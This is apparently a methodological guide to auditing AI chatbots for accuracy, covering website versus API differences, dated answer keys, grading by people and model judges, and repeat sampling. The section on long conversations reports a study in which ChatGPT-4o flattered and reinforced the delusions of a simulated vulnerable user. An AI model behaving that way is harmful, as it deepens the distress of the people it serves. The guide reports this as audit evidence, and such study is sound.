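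Their results also show why an auditor can't correct API figures by subtracting a fixed amount. On the safety questions, the API was more accurate than the website without search (88.5% to 85.9%) but less accurate with it (80.6% to 84.4%). Search lowered accuracy on both, but these benchmark questions don't depend on recent events, so the drop doesn't mean that search makes answers about new rules worse.

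Encarnación and colleagues pooled the sources from all three website answers and all three API answers, and found that the two sets had only 4% of cited pages in common. The website also has a side panel listing sources that the API does not return. An audit of which news outlets an assistant promotes should therefore use the website.

The medical content of the answers differed less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, these items overlapped by an average of 65% between two answers from the same surface, and by about 62% between an answer from ChatGPT and one from the API. The level of care that answers mentioned, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ significantly. This suggests that the API works reasonably well for checking the main content of advice, although 50 questions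 are too few to rule out a rare but dangerous omission.

Differences in style and manner were larger, and some reversed with the next model:

| Average across 50 questions | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Answers that ask the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |

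With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's, but with GPT-5.4 they were harder to read. The new model may not be the only cause of the change, because the GPT-5.4 tests also used web search and extended reasoning. Either way, such comparisons soon go out of date, so the auditor needs a new one after each major update.

### Long conversations

The widest gap between surfaces appeared in conversations with a user who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Kirgis and colleagues had another language model, Kimi K2, play a trusting person who was drawn to conspiracy theories or grand ideas, or who showed signs of mania. They ran each of 14 opening messages with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, on the website and through the API, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion,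 and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The score is the sum of these ratings for each reply, averaged over all replies.

ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API but 7.4 on the website. Its score for referring the user to outside help was about 40 times higher on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the harmful scores were close (1.95 through the API and 2.26 on the website), while the helpful score was higher through the API (5.05 against 3.22). With only 14 conversations through each, neither of the ChatGPT-5 differences is clear.

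The choice of surface also affects how much the newer model seems to have improved. ChatGPT-5 reduced harmful behaviour by about 85% when measured through the API, but by closer to 70% on the website. The two graders agreed only moderately on individual replies, but the main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

They also compared their API results for ChatGPT-5, collected in early October 2025, with mid-August results from the developer of the test they had adapted. In August, the replies contained roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, they contained much more helpful than harmful behaviour. Both tests requested the same model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". According to OpenAI, this name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model can change without any change to the auditor's code.

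### Is it the same model?

All four comparisons are limited because nobody outside the companies can confirm that a website and an API run the same model. Wang and colleagues matched them using the providers' documentation and the names on the websites, but providers generally do not disclose exactly which version produced an answer. Even OpenAI's statement about its "latest" names does not rule out differences. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two services built on the same underlying model can still differ in later training, filters or how much the company has compressed the model to save computing power.

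Some of the 3.4-point gap could therefore come from different models and not from anything the website adds. The cause matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what users read, because API results miss the difference either way. But an auditor who wants to explain an error needs to know the cause. If Claude gives the wrong deadline on its website and the right one through the API, the auditor can report both answers but can't say whether the hidden instructions, a filter or a different model is responsible.

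### Choosing a surface for the claim

Through the API, the auditor can send thousands of requests and control the settings. Many providers also offer snapshots, dated versions of a model, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", that they say they will not change. Another team can rerun the same test on the same snapshot. A fixed model also helps the auditor work out whether an answer changed because of the model or its sources.

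Website tests are slower. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in three hours. At that rate, asking 50 questions 20 times each takes about 20 hours.

Results from an old model snapshot can be stable and reproducible but unrepresentative, because users may now be using a different model. When Pu and colleagues returned to ChatGPT in August 2026, it no longer offered the GPT-5.4 setting they had tested in April.

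The auditor should choose the surface after deciding what the audit is meant to establish:

| Claim | Where to collect the answers |
|---|---|
| This model version, with these settings, gives the wrong deadline in 10% of requests | API, using a dated snapshot |
| People who use the assistant without an account see the wrong deadline | Website, logged out |
| Subscribers see the wrong deadline less often than free users | Website, with accounts on both plans |
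| The phone app shows the official date | Phone app |
| The company blocks questions about candidates | Website or app |

An auditor who needs both scale and realism can ask every question through the API and, at the same time, ask a random sample of them on the website. Suppose that 12% of 1,000 API answers are wrong, and that the auditor also asks 100 of the questions on the website. For nine of these, only the website answer is wrong, and for five, only the API answer is. The website's error rate is then four percentage points higher, which suggests that about 16% of website answers would be wrong across all 1,000 questions. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about three points lower to 11 points higher, so 100 pairs are too few to confirm a gap this small, though they can reveal a large one.

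### What auditors are allowed to do

The API is the simplest route both technically and legally because companies sell access to it so that software can send questions, although its terms of use still apply. Using a chatbot's website is more difficult. Wang and colleagues warn that the terms of service may restrict automated use even for research, and that others who repeat their audit could face legal or practical barriers. To avoid burdening the companies, the team stopped for two hours whenever it reached a rate limit, the maximum number of questions a provider accepts in a given time.

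Small audits can avoid automation. Pu and colleagues copied their ChatGPT answers from the website, including 300 for the main comparison. Research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand for 28 conversations. Whatever the method, auditors should read each product's terms before each wave (a complete round of questions) and keep a dated copy, because terms can change during a long study. They should also plan the number of questions to fit the rate limits. A university or newsroom that wants to automate a website audit should take legal advice first.

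Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may take legal action to discourage research, as some social media companies have done. They want legislators to create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who audit or monitor AI systems or study their users. Pu and colleagues propose that regulators require companies that offer consumer health AI to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer version. This would go further than a safe harbour because researchers could test the real product at scale without automating the website.

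Researchers would still have to check that such an API matched the product. Wang and colleagues argue that what a company supplies may differ from what users see, citing a 2026 audit of the data access that Meta and TikTok give researchers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives researchers some rights to data. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had joined this group as a "very large online search engine". It is the first AI chatbot in the group, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers could not yet rely on the new rights in early December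 2026.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. Under Article 40(12), unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. How much this will include is uncertain, because most of ChatGPT's answers go to a single user and are not published.

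It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate search from chat. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system", even if the Commission never designates it separately.

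The law already covers Google's AI Overviews. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether they harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites. The August decision does not give auditors of Claude a similar right of access.

Once the duties apply, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI which model version and hidden instructions ChatGPT was using on a given day. None of the four comparisons could establish this, but no one has yet tested whether the law obliges OpenAI to answer.

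## How is an answer judged wrong when the facts can change?

An auditor has to mark each answer against the facts as they stood when the assistant gave it, because an answer can be right one day and wrong the next. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of questions about financial data, 62 of 109 answers that were correct on 14 September failed on both of the next two days. Another nine passed on the 15th and failed on the 16th, and four did the reverse. Election rules change more slowly than share prices, but an audit that runs for months will have the same problem.

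### An answer key with dates

An answer key is the dated record of what counts as a correct answer to each question. When a fact changes, the auditor closes the old entry and adds a new one without deleting anything. Here is part of a key with invented opening hours.

| Question | Place | Correct answer | Valid from | Valid to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the election office close on weekdays? | Harrison County, West Virginia | 5 p.m. | 2 January 2025 | 31 May 2026 | County website, saved 4 May 2026 |
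| When does the election office close on weekdays? | Harrison County, West Virginia | 4 p.m. | 1 June 2026 | No end date | County notice, saved 1 June 2026 |

The answer "5 p.m." is correct on 20 May and outdated on 10 June, while "3 p.m." is false on both dates. The answer key includes the state because a Harrison County in another state may have different hours. The key also needs a saved copy of each source, since the county may overwrite its page before anyone disputes the result.

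The entry should match the date the question is about, which is not always the day it is asked. A voter who asks in May how long she will have to correct her ballot in November needs the rule that will apply in November. If the legislature has already passed a change that takes effect by then, the rule in force in May is the wrong answer.

Statistics that officials later revise need more than one date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark of financial facts, records both the period a figure describes and the day it was first published, and counts the first published value as correct. An auditor who asks about unemployment could do the same, or could add a new entry to the answer key at each revision.

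Dates can be harder to get right than the facts they apply to. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dated figures in Norwegian law, takes each start date from an explicit date or period in the text. If there is none, it uses the phrase "with effect from", and failing that, the day the law came into force. A final check of 40 entries confirmed all 40 figures and 38 of the start dates, but only 31 of the end dates. The nine end-date mismatches seem to come from two different definitions of a provision that covers a fixed period, so auditors should settle such definitions before they fill in the answer key.

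In 219 of the Norwegian entries, the previous and current figures were the same, so an assistant relying on the old law would still answer correctly. To catch outdated answers, an audit needs many facts whose value has changed.

Someone also has to keep the answer key up to date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) treats a question as time-sensitive only if it has a verifiable answer that can change. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels questions by how soon the answer is likely to change and whether that pace is steady. With labels like these, an auditor can recheck candidate lists every day before an election and office addresses once per wave. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) demonstrates that databases that store the dates of each fact can automate some of this work. Its method also checks the dates in a model's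 explanation, because a model can reach the right answer using the wrong dates.

An answer key based on a single source can mark a defensible answer as wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. A Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%. Answers that relied on a different source with different details made up about a third of all errors. An auditor who wants to know whether users are misled should accept every figure that a sound source supports, or name the source in the question.

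### Separating the kinds of error

Each answer needs one label for its content:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the current entry and includes every detail the key lists as essential |
| Incomplete | Everything in the answer is true, but an essential detail is missing |
| Outdated | The answer matches an earlier entry and not the current one |
| False | The answer matches no entry for this place, past or present |
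| Refused | The assistant declines to answer |

The auditor should count technical failures separately. The auditor should also record whether the cited page supports the answer, because a page can support a wrong answer. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which grew out of a review by journalists at the BBC and other public broadcasters, gives two examples of outdated answers. Copilot said NATO had 30 members when it had 32, accurately citing an outdated 2023 article. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, although the page it cited had the correct information. Only ChatGPT's answer is unsupported by its citation.

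Omissions can mislead as badly as false figures. In another of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events but left out that only 29 of them had enough data to assess. Graders will disagree about which omissions matter unless the answer key lists the essential details in advance.

Longer answers contain more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. Marking an answer wrong for any error therefore penalises assistants that give longer answers. A fairer method is to grade the claim that answers the question and count other errors separately.

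Multiple-choice questions would avoid most of this work, but they make assistants look better than they are. When Suzgun and colleagues tried both formats on one day's questions, accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and 70–71% without them.

### Grading by people

Graders should not know which assistant wrote an answer, because someone who expects a product to be unreliable may read its answers less charitably. The auditor can remove product names and distinctive formatting, then shuffle the answers from all waves. Graders also don't need to know when an answer was given if they see the answer key entry that applied that day and the entries before it.

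Two people should grade at least a sample independently. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because if most answers are correct, two careless graders who approve nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

Here *Pₒ* is the share of answers the graders agree on, and *Pₑ* is the share they would agree on by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

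Suppose two graders each mark 12 of 100 answers as wrong, with only seven answers in common. They agree on those seven and on 83 correct answers, so *Pₒ* is 0.90. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789. Kappa is therefore 0.111 / 0.211, or about 0.53. The graders agree on only seven of the 17 answers that at least one of them marked as wrong.

The auditor should calculate kappa from the marks the graders give before any discussion. The graders can then talk through their disagreements and leave any that remain to a third person. If a disagreement shows that an entry in the answer key is ambiguous, the auditor should rewrite the entry and regrade every answer to that question.

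### Finding likely errors without a key

An auditor can also look for answers that contradict each other. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. For 322 of them, Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, a passage taken from a website, on the same page. Three people graded these pairs for consistency and found that the overview and the snippet disagreed in about 33% of cases (32.3% in the detailed results).

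Direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up 1.8% of the 322 pairs. Mismatched numbers were much more common, at 18.7%. Another 11.8% had other mismatches, such as different conditions or a different level of risk. Among questions beginning with "when", the closest to questions about deadlines, 57.4% of the pairs had mismatched numbers.

If one box describes a food as safe in pregnancy and the other describes it as unsafe, at least one must be wrong or missing a condition, but the comparison doesn't show which. Some of the looser mismatches arose because the boxes covered different aspects of the question. Two boxes can also agree because both repeat the same outdated page. Comparing boxes is therefore best for choosing which answers a person should check first.

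Some evidence suggests that disagreement between an overview and the snippet points to a poor answer. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of results pages. Of these, 31% were consistent with the snippet, compared with 67% of the visible overviews. The hidden overviews were also far more often irrelevant to the question.

Hu and colleagues collected their data once and got the 33% by comparing two features on the same page, so the figure doesn't measure how often an AI Overview changes when the same search is repeated.

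Consistency was also the hardest quality to grade. Agreement among the three graders was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of graders. Agreement between the two who graded relevance was 0.98. Hu and colleagues used human graders partly because an earlier study of AI search had found only a moderate correlation, 0.62, between human and model grades.

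### Model judges

Large audits increasingly depend on a model judge, a language model that grades answers, because it can grade thousands in the time a person needs for a few dozen. The judge should receive the question, the answer, the relevant entries from the answer key and the grading rules. Without the key, it may mark a new fact as false because the change came after its training.

To validate a judge, people grade a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. Comparing their grades with the verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and its specificity, which is the share of correct answers it marks as correct. The sample should exclude answers the auditor used to improve the judge's instructions, or the judge will look more accurate than it is.

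According to its post *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI used model judges to grade the 12,542 answers in its study. It adjusted the judges until they agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. The post leaves the full method to a white paper and gives no kappa, sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot tell from it which kind of mistake the judges make.

Very different judges can each agree with experts on 86% of answers. Suppose experts find 20 wrong answers among 100. A lenient judge that catches six of them and raises no false alarms agrees with the experts on 86 answers. So does a harsh judge that catches all 20 but also marks 14 correct answers as wrong. The lenient judge would produce an error rate of 6% and the harsh one 34%, when the true rate is 20%. Forum AI's finding that about 30% of answers contained an error could likewise be too high or too low.

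Models seem more reliable at deciding whether an answer is wrong than at explaining why. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, all three model judges agreed on whether an answer was right in 94.7% of cases, but on the type of error in only 54.5%. Both figures measure agreement between models, which may make the same mistakes, rather than agreement with people. If an audit depends on distinguishing outdated answers from false ones, people should check those labels.

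Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models as essay graders and found that averaging a model's repeated grades made the result more stable but not more accurate.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the auditor knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula corrects the error rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

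Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of correct answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version for failures. An auditor who uses figures from Lee and colleagues must swap sensitivity and specificity, because they define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct.

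Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 10% of 1,000 answers as wrong. The true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. About 67 answers are therefore wrong, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also marks 47 of the 933 correct answers as wrong, so nearly half of the 100 apparent errors are false alarms.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the auditor has only estimated the judge's accuracy. If people had graded 100 wrong and 100 correct answers to validate this judge, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 12%. If they had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the audit and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 4% to 11%. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on a benchmark of human preferences, where none of seven judges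 was accurate enough to improve on human grades alone.

A judge is more useful for comparing many waves. The correction still works when the assistant's true error rate changes, provided the judge's own error rates stay the same. Any error in the estimated specificity then affects every wave equally, so it cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another.

Comparing assistants is riskier, because a judge may be better at grading one than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3. Using a single correction for both models could give a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Auditors should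 therefore validate the judge separately for each assistant.

### When the judge changes

Suppose an update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 while the assistant stays the same. The judge still catches 53 of the 67 wrong answers, but it now wrongly flags 93 correct answers instead of 47. The observed error rate rises from 10% to about 14.7%. An auditor who kept using the old specificity would estimate the true rate at about 13% and report that the assistant's errors had nearly doubled.

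Model judges often score differently after an upgrade. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score shifted by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000 in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than its predecessor. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades on research proposals and also found no consistent direction of change. One new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. Both studies had judges rate quality on a scale, and scores probably shift less when a judge only compares an answer with a key.

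The safest course is to keep the judge and its instructions the same throughout, using either a dated snapshot or a downloadable model that the auditor stores. Snapshots can disappear, and one of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable midway through the study.

An anchor set, a fixed collection of answers graded by people, can reveal a change in the judge. The current judge grades the same answers again at intervals. Since the answers and human grades stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the results beyond their usual variation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used this method to detect a real change of judge version in all 60 test runs. Li also warns against running an ordinary significance test after every new grade, which raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

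The anchor set must be large enough to detect the change that matters. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, but the smallest shift needed about 100. For right-or-wrong grades, a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 means that only five more of every 100 correct answers are marked wrong, so an auditor would need several hundred anchors to detect it reliably.

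A judge that stays frozen for years may grade the answers of newer assistants badly. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges retrained on newer answers graded those answers better, and graded older answers nearly as well as the old judges did. An auditor who switches judges should check the new one against human grades, then use it to regrade the stored answers from every earlier wave. The new judge must still mark each answer against the key entry that applied when the assistant gave it.

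## How many times must each question be asked?

An assistant can give different answers to the same question, so auditors have to decide how often to repeat each one. The number depends on the claim they want to make. To estimate an overall error rate, they can usually ask each question once or twice and spend the rest of the budget on more questions. To make a claim about one question, such as the registration deadline in Michigan, they need about 20 repeats or more, spread over the days the claim covers.

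### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random, favouring likelier tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Each choice depends on the text so far, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

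Models often give different answers to identical requests, even at a temperature of zero, where they always pick the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which researchers sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

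The cause is that computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which no outside auditor can control.

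Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running open models. Auditors could use this mode for a model judge they run themselves, but they can't switch it on inside ChatGPT.

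All 1,000 Feynman answers gave the same date of birth. They first diverged just after it, where 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". An auditor who compared whole texts would have found the system very unstable, even though the date never varied. Auditors should therefore measure variation in what they intend to report.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is a mistake unless the product uses the same temperature. Suppose a model must choose between two dates and picks the wrong one 40% of the time. At temperature zero it would always pick the right one, and the audit would miss an error that reaches four users in ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also shows that a lower temperature can make the overall score less precise, because questions the model sometimes gets wrong become ones it always or never gets wrong.

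Retrieval can add more variation than the model does. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit posts and comments. The researchers took 10,000 questions from real posts, half from large communities and half from small ones, and sent the whole set three times, with about five hours between runs.

| | Large communities | Small communities |
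|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median Jaccard overlap of sources | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nearly identical text when the sources were identical | 89.6% | 74.8% |

When the sources differed, the text was almost never the same (one of 8,657 pairs from large communities). Goyal and colleagues conclude that nearly all the variation comes from retrieval and that the model writes much the same answer whenever it gets the same posts. Reddit would produce a similar pattern if it saved answers, because it would return the old sources and text together. The researchers write that the system answers each request afresh, but outsiders cannot check this. An assistant that searches the whole web may also behave differently.

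Answers may also vary because a company is experimenting on its users. Online companies often try a new version on a random share of users before releasing it to everyone, and an AI company could do the same with a model, a system prompt or a method of choosing sources, without telling anyone. If the company assigns versions by account, 20 repeats from one account will all come from the same version, and the answers will look more consistent than they are across users. Auditors can reduce this risk by spreading repeats over several accounts or logged-out sessions.

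### Measuring the noise floor

The auditor finds the noise floor by asking the same questions again before changing anything. The gap between runs should be short. Goyal and colleagues left five hours between runs, rather than days or weeks, because they wanted to measure only the system's own variation, and new posts and votes would have changed Reddit's index over a longer gap.

They also compared answers to different questions from the same community, to see how much overlap the topic alone would produce. The median overlap in sources was 0.00, well below the 0.60 between repeats of the same question. The median overlap in the communities that the answers drew on was 0.08, compared with 0.75 between repeats.

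How much results vary between runs depends on what is being measured. The sources on Reddit Answers varied a great deal, but refusals hardly did. The system refused about 1% of questions in every run, and 99.5% of questions had the same outcome in all three runs. Two or three repeats would probably be enough to show that Reddit Answers refuses a question, but not to show which posts it relies on.

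The noise floor also differs between products. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same queries to three AI search engines once a day for nine days and compared the websites they cited. The median Jaccard overlap between two answers to the same query was about 0.3 for Google's Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. Two Gemini answers to the same query almost never cited exactly the same websites. If an auditor changed the location and found an overlap of 0.3, that would suggest that location affects Perplexity's citations, but it would be normal for Gemini even without a change of location.

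### More repeats or more questions?

For an overall error rate, extra questions usually add more precision than extra repeats. Suppose an auditor draws *Q* questions from a large pool and collects *K* answers to each. Question *i* has its own probability of failure, *pᵢ*. The variance of the average error rate, which measures its uncertainty, then follows in four steps:

1. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. The variance of a single answer to question *i* is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).
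2. If the answers are independent, the average of *K* of them has a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*K*. Call the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over all questions *W*, the within-question variance.
3. Some questions are harder than others, so *pᵢ* also varies from question to question. Call this between-question variance *B*. The two kinds of variation add up, which gives *B* + *W*/*K* for one question.
4. Averaging over *Q* independent questions divides this by *Q*.

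The result is:

variance = *B*/*Q* + *W*/(*QK*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the audit's figure and the true rate for the whole pool. Miller derives the same formula for tests of language models. Asking more questions shrinks both terms of the variance, while repeating each question more times shrinks only the second.

In an invented audit of 100 questions, 80 never fail, ten always fail and ten fail half the time. The error rate is (10 + 5)/100, or 15%. Only the last ten questions have any within-question variance, 0.25 each, so *W* is (10 × 0.25)/100 = 0.025. The average of the squared failure probabilities is (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.25)/100 = 0.125. Subtracting the square of the error rate, 0.0225, gives a *B* of 0.1025.

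| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Asking each question ten times instead of once takes ten times as many requests and barely improves the estimate. Using the same 1,000 requests to ask 1,000 questions of the same kind once each would cut the standard error by more than two-thirds. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, would then run from 13% to 17%, compared with 9% to 21% for 100 questions asked ten times.

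Repeats help more when the outcomes of many questions are uncertain. In one of Miller's examples, the questions' failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

An auditor can find out which case applies by running a small pilot that asks each question twice. Two answers disagree if one is right and the other wrong, and *W* is half the share of questions on which this happens. *B* is *r*(1 − *r*) − *W*, where *r* is the overall error rate. In the invented audit, the two answers would disagree on 5% of questions. Real chatbots can be about this consistent, since two website answers to the same question disagreed 5.2% of the time in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. They tried to keep web search off, and answers from assistants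 that search may well disagree more often.

Each new question adds a cost, because somebody has to write it and research the answer key. According to a standard result from survey sampling, the best number of answers per question is √(*cW*/*B*), where *c* is the cost of a new question divided by the cost of one more answer. The invented audit should collect three or four answers per question if *c* is 50, but only one if *c* is 2.

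When an audit asks the same list of questions every week, *B* drops out of the formula for the difference between two weeks, because the hard questions are hard in both. If only chance varied between two waves of the invented audit, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points with one answer per question and 0.7 with ten. Repeats therefore help an auditor much more in detecting a change on a fixed list than in estimating the error rate for questions in general.

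The standard error accounts only for chance variation. Auditors rarely choose their questions at random from a defined pool, and if they favour difficult topics, asking more questions or repeating them more often will not correct the bias.

### Repeats are not new questions

If an auditor asks 100 questions ten times each and treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error will be too small. In the invented audit, it would be 1.1 points instead of the correct 3.2. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on tests of AI-written code, gives the factor by which this mistake understates the variance: 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ, where ρ is *B*/(*B* + *W*). In the invented audit, ρ is about 0.8, so the factor is about 8.2. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

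Auditors should group paraphrases and translations of a question in the same way, along with questions about the same text. For a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

Mistakes like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. The usual confidence interval also relies on an approximation that works for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the 9% to 21% interval above may be a little too narrow.

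### Bootstrap intervals and sample size

The bootstrap is a way to calculate a confidence interval when no simple formula fits. The auditor treats the collected answers as a stand-in for all the answers the system might give. From 200 answers, a computer draws 200 at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some answers come up more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the figure being estimated from this new set, then repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

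Sielinski applied this to citations. ChatGPT wrote 200 queries, including some duplicates, for each of three topics: bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins. Besides the daily runs in February 2026, Sielinski sent the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours, 25 times in all. Sielinski works for the company IQRush and wrote the paper for marketers who want to know how often AI answers cite a website, so the advice may reflect commercial interests.

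In one set of SearchGPT answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of all citations (bootstrap interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). Sielinski concludes from the overlap that a marketer cannot tell which site SearchGPT cites more. That is probably right here, since a rough calculation that treats the two sites as independent puts the difference between about −0.5 and 7.5 points. But overlap is a poor test in general, because two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is clear. A better test is to calculate the difference within each bootstrap draw and take an interval for that difference.

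Shares also changed within hours. During the ten-minute runs, Tom's Guide's share on SearchGPT ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%, and Runner's World's share on Perplexity from 12.0% to 14.6%. The cited pages are very unlikely to have changed much in four hours. The paper also reports such figures for Gemini, but says in its limitations that Gemini was not part of the ten-minute runs.

To get an interval five percentage points wide around a site's share of citations, Sielinski recommends 40–50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. SearchGPT probably needs more queries than Gemini partly because its answers contain only six or seven citations each, compared with about 40 in a Gemini answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Sielinski doubts that any affordable number of queries is enough for SearchGPT.

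These numbers don't apply to error rates, because an answer with 40 citations still gets only one grade. If the error rate is 15%, a confidence interval five points wide requires about 780 questions, each asked once. The earlier numbers still support asking many different questions, because they count queries on a topic, not repeats of a single query.

Sielinski also advises auditors to fix the sample size in advance. On SearchGPT, the interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more answers came in, so an auditor who stopped as soon as it looked narrow enough would overstate the precision. One likely reason is that similar queries were bunched together, which auditors can avoid by shuffling the queries.

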